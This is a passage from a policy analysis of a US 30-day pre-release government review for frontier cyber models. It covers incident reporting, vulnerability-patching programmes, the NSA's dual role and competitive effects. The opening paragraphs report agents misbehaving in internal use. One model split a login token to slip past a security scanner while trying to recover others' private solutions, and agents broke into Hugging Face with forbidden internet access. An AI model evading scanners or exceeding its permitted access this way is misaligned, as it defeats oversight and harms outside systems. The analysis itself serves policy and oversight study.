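A good argument against banning internal use until a government test is complete is that use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's standard tests missed failures in the model that posted to GitHub, and staff found them only because they were using it. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, so the model split a login token in two to get it past the scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added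 a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Limited, closely monitored use seems better than either a ban or unrestricted use.

Government testing of every internal model also looks unrealistic, because even 30 evaluations a year would be hard to staff. Inspecting a developer's sandboxes and alarms would take less work, and outside auditors could do some of it. The new Super Intelligence Force has a December deadline concerning such auditors. More testers would also add a little risk. OpenAI has disclosed that a badly configured test at Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, gave models access to the public internet.

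### Continuing access, retesting and incident reports

Officials could address changes after release most directly by keeping access to the model and testing it again as tools and budgets grow. The American agreements of 2024 already provided for this, and UK AISI was still publishing findings about Astra weeks after its launch. The main drawback is that retesting would take staff time from the same small teams that test new models.

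Retesting only after major changes would save some of that time, but "major" would need a definition. Version numbers are a poor guide because developers can choose them freely. It would be better to have the developer run the same automated tests on every update, including new tools, and return to the government if the score rose by more than a set amount. OpenAI says it has built automated evaluations to support more frequent testing, so the burden should be tolerable. However, developers would be marking their own work, so officials would need to repeat some of the tests to check the results.

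Incident reporting is less burdensome than either, and it covers models that nobody plans to release. At LawAI's August event, its head of US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal use. The Medicare case supports him, and it shows that a reporting duty needs a competent recipient as well as a deadline. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a public mailbox. Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email the next day, but the case reached the country's cyber intelligence agency only on 15 September, five days after OpenAI sent the email.

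The public record also depends heavily on which companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluator, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Because the companies chose what to disclose, these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. Voluntary reporting can make the most open company look the worst, which is a good reason to require all companies to report. In September OpenAI was preparing a voluntary reporting framework, and some safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they doubted it would be enough.

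Reports of completed attacks come too late to protect the first victim. Most shutdown orders, such as those in a House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would also have come too late, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until days after they broke in. A duty to report near misses would have had a better chance of preventing the breach, because an OpenAI team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks earlier. Officials might have understood these signs no better than OpenAI did, but someone at the company would have had to write down what the agents were doing and ask whether it was safe to continue.

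## What defenders gain from the head start and who else may learn from it

The window's other aim is to give defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. Early-access programmes already give some idea of how much software gets repaired. Models find flaws very quickly, but people still take weeks or months to fix them, so a short head start protects far fewer computers than one would expect from the headline figures.

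### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Four things have to happen before a computer is safer:

1. A model reads a program's code and reports a possible flaw.
2. Someone reproduces the flaw to confirm that it is real.
3. The maintainer, meaning the company or volunteer responsible for the program, writes a fix, tests it and releases it as a patch.
4. Users install the patch.

Attackers can use the flaw against any unpatched computer. The patch can even help them, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes.

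Researchers therefore usually withhold the details of a vulnerability for a while. The industry convention, which Anthropic follows, is to publish them 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. A 30-day head start is shorter than either period.

### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and offered up to $100 million in credits to them and more than 40 other organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, from over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

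The partners mostly search their own software. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, so outsiders can't judge how well the main part of the programme is working.

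Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which small teams of volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the company had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainers had fixed 629.

Anthropic says the main obstacle is the time people need to check each finding. False alarms seem to be a smaller obstacle, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Maintainers are also short of time, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

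Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more sceptical. Nearly five months into the programme, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger. The dashboard showed 421 flaws fixed, but the ledger showed only 202. Claude had also rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The severity gap matters more than the difference in fix counts, because it suggests that many of the "serious" flaws in the headline figures are fairly ordinary.

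OpenAI's Daybreak reaches more organisations, partly through intermediaries. *Daybreak* (2026) describes a partner programme in which security firms such as CrowdStrike and Cisco use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf, so the customers benefit without getting the models themselves. OpenAI also reported that its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases and that over 500,000 of its findings had been fixed. Software classified most of these as fixed, and OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings, so the figure is hard to interpret.

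Daybreak's open-source project, Patch the Planet, is easier to assess. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts check each flaw and often write the patch before contacting the maintainer. The table compares it with Anthropic's open-source work. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. One total for Patch the Planet comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, and the larger one comes from Trail of Bits and is undated but probably later.

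| Open-source programme | Flaws | Fixes released or accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's total | 858 identified | 143 | 17% |
| Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits' total | 2,055 reported | 472 | 23% |

The programmes chose different projects and count slightly different things, so small differences mean little. Still, Patch the Planet's higher share is consistent with the idea that maintainers can act faster on a finished patch than on a report alone.

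Finding software flaws keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with ordinary access to a machine gain greater control of it. The run also produced patches and cost $1.2 million in total, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Attackers with a comparable model could presumably find such flaws for a similar price, and they wouldn't need to wait for a maintainer to accept a patch before using them.

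### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the administration launched on 14 July, comes from the same executive order as the window. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, the Treasury manages it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War. Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated vulnerability reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

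At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but it gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the clearinghouse would achieve. Without a count of patches, outsiders cannot compare Gold Eagle with Glasswing or Daybreak.

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, thinks the clearinghouse could help if the government funds it properly. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE had too few analysts, and that reports could go unreviewed for weeks or months. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she also argues that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches only among its participants, and that it can't set one order of patching that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

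Alex Stamos, who organised the letter against the Fable ban, sees no need for Gold Eagle. Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and he would rather see that agency restaffed. His objection seems right about the Treasury, which has little experience of this work. But the government knows which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, so Gold Eagle could tell operators which of several hundred patches to install first, which companies can't do.

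Companies also have legal reasons not to share information. *The Catch in Trump's New Bank Cybersecurity Hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share some kinds of cyber threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

### What thirty days can buy

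Partners get the model only after the government's 30 days, so defenders outside government may have repaired nothing by then. The calculation below assumes that partners have the model for 30 days, so it is a generous estimate of what defenders gain.

Suppose a company that makes server software scans its code on the first day and finds 1,000 real flaws. Checking them takes five days. Fixes then take 14 days on average, the figure Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws found by Mythos. Customers install half of the patches within 55 days of release, as Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found for flaws attackers were known to be exploiting.

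Let *t* be the days left after the checking, and suppose that both delays follow an exponential distribution, with daily rates *a* = 1/14 for fixing and *b* = ln 2/55 ≈ 0.0126 for installing. The share of flaws with a patch is then

*F* = 1 − e^(−*at*),

and the share of vulnerable installations that customers have repaired, averaged over all the flaws, is

*I* = 1 − (*a* e^(−*bt*) − *b* e^(−*at*))/(*a* − *b*).

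With a 30-day head start, *t* is 25.

| Head start | Flaws with a patch | Vulnerable installations repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 44% | 2% |
| 30 days | 83% | 15% |
| 90 days, as in the abandoned draft order | Nearly 100% | 58% |

The company does well in 30 days, but its customers remain mostly exposed. If it ran the software on its own computers, as a cloud provider does, it could install each patch immediately and would be about 83% protected. Thirty days is therefore very useful to a company that runs its own code, but much less useful to one that sells software for others to run. Browsers and phones that update themselves fall in between.

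The real figures may well be worse, because Anthropic gave its two-week average when maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and an average over finished repairs leaves out the slow ones. Some repairs also need a lot of coordination. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to deal with critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Even when a patch is available, some customers never install it. Microsoft patched a severe Windows flaw in April 2026, and the government added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws four months later, on 18 August, according to a list compiled by SANS, a security training organisation.

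Still, defenders can benefit from a head start without fixing everything. They can begin with the flaws that would do the most damage, and they can tighten passwords, network settings and monitoring without waiting for a patch. They also have good reason to move quickly. Attacks now come an average of seven days before the patch, according to a figure from the security firm Mandiant cited by Cybersecurity Dive, and defenders can get ahead of such attacks only by finding and fixing the flaws first.

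The head start also ends as soon as someone else has a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have a model like Mythos within six to 12 months, although according to Axios, GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos a month earlier. Holding back one developer's model for 30 days gives defenders little if another company already sells a similar model with safeguards that an attacker can break.

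### Early notice has leaked before

Each extra partner adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.2% chance of a serious leak (an invented figure) and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one such leak is about 10% with 50 partners and about 33% with 200.

A leak could give outsiders access to the model or to a list of unfixed flaws. The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but it can't take back a stolen list.

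Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has told selected security firms about flaws shortly before the company releases patches, so their products can block attacks from the first day. In March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows tool for controlling a computer from a distance, and within days attack code appeared on a Chinese website. The code seemed to match information Microsoft had given to members. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

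The 2025 case is less clear. Attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. Members of the programme had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft traced the earliest attempts to 7 July, the day before it released its patches. Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether the programme had leaked. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak, because a researcher had demonstrated the original attack at a hacking contest in May and others could have worked it out. In August Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that make companies report flaws to the government.

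Microsoft kept the programme going after both episodes, presumably because it thought early warnings prevented more attacks than leaks caused. But its members learn about flaws that Microsoft is about to patch, so a leak gives attackers a lead of days or a couple of weeks, whereas a Glasswing partner may know about flaws that stay unfixed for months. This risk is partly offset because each partner mostly has a list of flaws in its own software, while Microsoft sends the same details to every member.

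Gold Eagle makes that somewhat less reassuring, because it collects flaws from many organisations in one place. "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" Moussouris asks. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November. The clearinghouse's reports pass through Carnegie Mellon's platform, so the breach isn't direct evidence about Gold Eagle, but it is unlikely to encourage companies to trust the department with their secrets.

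### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA, which sets the threshold for covered models, also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and unpatched flaws help it do that. Foreign governments and American hospitals often run the same software, so a flaw that the NSA can use to spy on a foreign government may also let criminals into a hospital's computers.

The NSA also defends American systems. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw that it could have kept for spying, and CPO Magazine cites reports that the NSA and CISA have used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. But for years the NSA kept another Windows flaw secret and used it in an attack tool called EternalBlue. After someone stole and published the tool, attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

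The US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a flaw must submit it if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Other agencies then say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree, a board weighs the danger to people who use the software against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The board's members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the NSA, which also provides the secretariat. The board reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

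The charter predates any model that could do this work, but its test does not depend on how an agency found the flaw. A flaw that NSA staff find with a company's unreleased model should therefore go through the process like any other. The process has at least three weaknesses, though.

The charter allows exceptions when an agreement with a partner restricts what the government can do with the information. The executive order's nondisclosure requirements are meant to protect the developer, but a badly written requirement could keep a flaw out of the normal review.

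The process also handles flaws one at a time. The government disclosed 39 in 2023, according to a report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which did not say how many were kept secret. OpenAI confirmed 948 flaws in a single run on Linux. If officials had to discuss each of those, they would either need years or start approving them in bulk.

The third weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the process covers only flaws an agency already knows about, while a model can find new ones. During the 30 days, the NSA could learn which kinds of software the model is good at attacking and plan what to look for later, without having any flaws to submit.

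None of this shows that the NSA has used a model under review for espionage, and the agency may regard the 30 days as too short and too closely logged to be worth the trouble. The order also allows for limits on how the government uses a model, and the unpublished framework may set some. A sensible limit would let the government use the model only for testing and defence, and require it to send every flaw it finds to the maintainer. CISA set a loose precedent in a 2020 directive, in which it told civilian agencies not to put flaws reported to them by outside researchers through the equities process.

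The case for disclosure is also getting stronger, because flaws don't stay secret for as long as they used to. The security company Wiz found the PHP flaws independently of OpenAI's project, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If two friendly teams with good models keep finding the same flaws, a hostile team probably will too.

The NSA's double role could also make Gold Eagle less useful. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings. Foreign software makers in particular may hesitate to report unfixed flaws in their products to a body that the Department of War helps run.

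### Organisations without early access

About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Those left out can't search their own systems with the new model, so they may be exposed for longer. OpenAI similarly argued in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that too many defenders still lacked access to frontier models. Both companies have a commercial reason to want wider access because they sell it, though they may still be right.

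The usual reply is that everyone benefits from shared fixes. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. Once the maintainers had fixed it, the repair was available to every company that used wolfSSL, whether or not it took part in Glasswing. If early access goes to the people who maintain widely used code, a few hundred partners can protect a very large number of others.

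This reply holds up well for widely used software that updates itself. It is much weaker for a bank's own programs, which no partner will examine, and for industrial equipment that operators can't easily shut down to install a patch. Organisations that are slow to update may be worse off for a while, since attackers can learn from each new patch where to look.

Rural hospitals and local utilities, which the order singles out for help, tend to have this last problem. They write little software themselves, so a frontier model would probably help them less than someone to install patches. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to critical infrastructure operators, community banks and local governments, among others. Credits alone would help hospitals and utilities find more flaws without giving them more staff to fix them, but the offer could help if security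 firms do the work on their behalf.

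## How the window changes competition between developers

OpenAI's offer of subsidised access is also a way to win customers, and frontier model developers compete hard for them. The window affects this competition mainly by making some developers wait longer than others. Some developers also know the rules better, or can sell to trusted partners while everyone else waits.

### A simple model of delay

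Suppose one developer finishes a model *L* days before its nearest rival finishes an equally good one. If the leader waits *d*₁ days before releasing its model and the rival waits *d*₂ days, customers see a lead of

*L* − (*d*₁ − *d*₂) days.

A pre-release window changes the leading developer's lead only if the leader and its rival wait different lengths of time. Suppose the leader would otherwise release its model 60 days before the rival. If only the leader waits 30 days, it loses half its lead. If both wait 30 days, the lead stays at 60 days. If the leader's tests overrun and it waits 75 days while the rival doesn't wait at all, the rival releases 15 days before the leader.

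Even when every developer waits a month, customers get each model a month late and developers lose a month of sales. Developers lose that month only once, because after the first delay models come out at the same intervals as before, unless waiting also slows work on the next model.

Delaying a release by a month can cost a developer substantial revenue. The programmer Simon Willison quotes press reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $40 billion after the launch of GPT-5.6, up 35% in the quarter to date. That is an increase of about $10 billion a year. If GPT-5.6 had produced the whole increase on launch day, waiting another 30 days would have cost OpenAI about $850 million in sales. The actual loss must be lower, since other products were growing too and customers take time to switch, but it could well run into hundreds of millions.

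Leads of 60 days also seem long compared with those of last summer. The table uses public release dates, and its last column is calculated as if only the first developer had waited another 30 days.

| First model | Next major model from a rival | Gap in days | Share of the gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 30 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 15 | 200% |
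| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 41 | 73% |

These gaps are only a rough guide to *L*, because they already include any waiting that the developers did, and a rival's new model doesn't end a lead unless it is as good. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, a letter from the corporate card company Ramp, still called Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market after GPT-5.6 had come out. Even so, a 30-day wait that applied to only one of the leading laboratories could easily change which of them had the newest model on sale.

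The ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 kept it unavailable until 1 July. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, it would have had five days without competition from its main rival's best model. The government's request instead held GPT-5.6 back until 9 July, eight days after Fable returned. The restriction on OpenAI therefore offset some of the competitive harm that the ban had done to Anthropic, probably unintentionally.

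### Where the advantages come from

Delay is one of five ways the window could favour some companies over others. The table lists the likely winners and losers from each.

| Source of advantage | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal delay | Open-weight and foreign developers, and closed rivals with shorter reviews | The leading closed laboratory, newcomers with an unfamiliar kind of model, and customers left out of the partner stage |
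| Knowledge of unpublished rules | Large laboratories that officials briefed | Newcomers, open-weight developers and foreign firms |
| Fixed costs of secure access and cleared staff | Large laboratories | Newcomers that reach the frontier |
| Early sales to trusted partners | Large laboratories with suitable customers, and the partners themselves | Newcomers, foreign firms that officials exclude, and customers left out |
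| Official approval | Closed laboratories that go through review | Open-weight developers, and newcomers and foreign firms without a review |

A company can appear on both sides. Anthropic may lose days to the review and gain from nearly everything else.

### Unequal waits

The order allows "up to" 30 days, so two developers can both comply but wait very different lengths of time. One may submit its model when every testing team is busy. Officials may also take longer over a company they distrust. In *Locked Down*, an essay on growing state control of AI, Leicht expects officials who see models first to be tempted to "slow-roll" their tests and "call back on Monday instead of Friday". They could do this without refusing anything, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell deliberate slowness from thorough testing.

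Even fair officials may keep the leading developer waiting longest, because they have to work out how to test something new. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found this pattern in high-risk medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration took 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve the first device in each category than to approve later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

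Technological novelty explained little of why pioneers in new product categories waited longer for approval than later entrants. Approvals got meaningfully faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines, which suggests that pioneers waited longer because the agency was unsure what to ask. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if long waits hurt them more.

If the same ratio applied to the window and the first model of a new kind took the full 30 days, later ones would take about 22. The leader would lose nearly eight days, or 13% of a 60-day lead. That is a modest disadvantage, and the comparison with devices is loose. For drugs, the pattern is reversed. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter et al., 2010) found that the FDA approved the first treatments for a disease faster than later ones, which makes sense when patients have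 no other treatment. Frontier models are probably more like devices, because nobody needs a new model as urgently as a dying patient needs a drug, and officials can reuse the tests they build for one Mythos-class model on the next.

### Rules that only some developers have read

A developer that has seen the framework can plan its launch around it, while others must guess whether their models are covered, how much security the government expects and whether they may take part at all. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

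On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the text. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could influence the structure of the market, help those companies capture their regulator and "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". They accepted that the government might need to keep some parts secret.

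Reports differ on how many developers were left out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the preview, but Fortune (2026) listed "a variety of smaller companies" among those at the August meeting. These reports can both be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out most of the others. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, which fits better with the complaint that smaller companies were excluded.

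The exclusion may do little harm at first, because most of the companies left out don't have a model that the framework covers. It will matter more as one of them approaches the frontier, because its managers will have to tell investors when they can start selling, and they will know less about that than OpenAI or Google does. The large developers' advantage is imperfect, since they couldn't keep a copy of the text and key terms in it are undefined, but they can call the officials who wrote it.

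Stern's result about guidelines suggests an easy remedy. Officials could publish the procedure, including how to apply and when the review period starts, while keeping the hacking tasks classified. This would help newcomers most and might also shorten reviews, because fewer developers would begin one with the wrong model or inadequate security.

Industry groups complained about uncertainty before the framework existed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that in June the Software & Information Industry Association called for a formal process instead of one-off licences. Some companies were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. A large company can afford lobbyists to ask on its behalf, but a start-up may have to wait.

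### Fixed costs, early customers and official approval

Developers in the window need secure facilities, detailed access logs and staff who can work with government testers, ideally with security clearances. Much of this costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If the process cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend about 0.01% of its revenue on it, and a company with $100 million would spend 5%.

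Drug regulation is the standard warning that approval rules can hurt smaller companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies with British ones after the United States tightened its approval rules in 1962. Smaller American companies became much less productive at research, while the largest ones gained enough from weaker competition to offset their own losses. But drug approval requires years of clinical trials, whereas the window adds only a month and some security work.

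The cost of the review will also rarely decide whether a newcomer survives, because a company that trains its own frontier model has already spent far more on computing. The harder case is a small company that takes an existing open-weight model, trains it further for hacking and sells access to security teams without publishing the new weights. Its product might be closed, dangerous and among the best at its task, so the framework could cover a company with 30 employees and no staff with security clearances.

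Developers may gain more from trusted partners. These partners get a new model before their competitors do, and the developer gets a head start in selling to them. For example, a security company among the 20 or so that got the GPT-5.6 preview could have spent 13 days building a product on the model before its rivals had access.

Developers appear to propose partners from their own customer lists, so a company that already sells to large banks has many candidates. A newcomer may have no customers that officials would approve. Foreign customers are in an even worse position because officials may not accept them at all.

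It is less certain how long an early sale keeps a customer. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two companies' models minimal, but most businesses seem to buy from only one. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on payments by one financial company's customers, found that only 15% of software companies and start-ups with significant spending on OpenAI or Anthropic bought from both. So customers can switch easily but often don't, which gives the first seller some advantage.

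Government review might also help developers sell models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that a rigorous American review would give foreign governments a reason to choose American models. Rasser points to FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services, which he credits with speeding up federal purchases. Nolan reported a fear among open-weight developers that buyers would turn to closed models they regard as "government-approved".

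For now, approval probably has little commercial value. The government issues no certificate, keeps its findings secret and denies that it approves releases, so developers have nothing to show customers. A month of NSA examination might put off some foreign buyers. Rasser's argument is stronger for the public, statutory review he proposes than for the existing window.

### Open-weight developers and the exemption

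The exemption for open-weight models seems to benefit their developers, who can release whenever they like without building a secure facility or negotiating a partner list. A company trying to catch up with the leaders gains the most, because it can release its models while the leaders wait.

Several open-weight developers nonetheless dislike their exemption from review. They may lose cautious buyers to reviewed models. They also can't count on the exemption lasting when they plan next year's models, and they may have no say in the rules that replace it.

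The exemption also gives closed developers an incentive to publish their weights and avoid the 30-day wait, but few will do this with their best models. Competition from hosting companies selling the same model would normally cost them far more than 30 days of sales. The incentive is stronger for a company like Meta or Nvidia, which can make money from a popular model in other ways.

The exemption is harder to defend on security grounds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, concludes that the security value of a restriction depends on whom it delays and for how long. A wait for closed American models delays an attacker only if no comparable open model exists. If one exists, the attacker downloads it while paying customers wait for the closed model. The best closed models are still much better at hacking than open ones, so the delay provides some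 security, but it will provide less as open models improve.

If the United States restricted open-weight releases as well, its own developers would likely lose users to Chinese competitors, since most universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model and will use whatever good one they can download. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts this shift and reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. The article cautions that downloads don't necessarily lead to products or revenue. The figures may also include repeat downloads by the same user.

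### What users did during the June restrictions

The ban on Fable 5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when one developer's best model is missing from the market. It began three days after launch, before many businesses had come to depend on the model, so it may be a fair stand-in for a delayed release.

Investors expected Chinese developers to gain. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the ban. According to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology.

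The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) has the most detailed usage figures. It measured traffic in tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's share.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, launch and ban | 23–29 June, during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
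| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 59.1% |

The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but by only 1.5 points from the week before Fable 5 was released. Total traffic also grew during June from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so Anthropic was handling roughly a fifth more tokens at the end of the month than at the beginning. The combined share of the five Chinese companies fell from 66.8% to 65.8%, so Zhipu seems to have won most of its users from other Chinese developers.

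Zhipu's rise is also a bit smaller than it looks, because the post's weekly shares appear to leave out its older model, GLM-5.1, which was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of traffic. Zhipu's new model cost far less than Fable 5 and scored well on coding tests, so it would probably have gained users without any ban. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates the rise of Chinese open models on the platform to March, three months before the restrictions.

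OpenRouter's users are not typical customers, and token counts are a poor measure of spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of the platform's tokens in August but roughly half of all spending.

Many Fable 5 users went back to an older Anthropic model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared programmers who lost Fable 5 in the ban with a control group who used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. It found no gain from Fable 5 in how often their proposed code changes were accepted into projects, although Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on a standard coding test and Opus 4.8 only 69.2%. The study covers only people using Anthropic's own coding tool, so it leaves out those who switched to a rival. But if an older model does the job nearly as well, a month's delay hurts ordinary customers less than one would expect from the benchmark scores.

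Business payments show a similar pattern, though the data are noisy. In Slash's data, Anthropic's share of AI spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 30%. Customers may have left Anthropic during the ban and then returned. A few large invoices could also explain the shift, because total spending in the sample fell by more than a third between May and June and then doubled. Slash also found that 27% of software companies and start-ups bought from both developers in June, compared with 15% in July. Some may have bought OpenAI's models as a backup during the ban, but without a figure for May this is a guess.

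Ramp's larger sample shows little lasting damage. In July, 43.5% of American businesses in its index paid Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and first-time buyers of AI were still choosing American suppliers. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after the model returned. Ramp attributed this to the high price, but the limits Anthropic placed on the returning model may also have contributed.

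The averages can hide serious harm to particular customers. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued over the directive on 23 June and told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. A small company that builds its product around one model can lose much more than a programmer who can easily switch to another.

### The argument about Chinese rivals

The objection that a window would slow American companies while China caught up helped stop the first signing. In the delay model, the Chinese rival's wait is always zero, so every day an American developer waits shortens its lead by a day.

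The effect of a pre-release window on competition with Chinese developers depends on the size of the American lead. Gordon reported that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the best models. A 30-day wait would use up a third of a three-month lead and a sixth of a six-month one. The American developer would still be well ahead and could keep working on its next model during the wait. If Chinese companies learn mainly by copying the outputs of released American models, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege, a later release might slow them down.

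Price is a bigger problem for American companies than a month's delay. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 cost $50. A customer who is happy with a model from three months ago can already save more than 90% per token. But Chinese models may not stay cheap. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models once speed and token use were counted.

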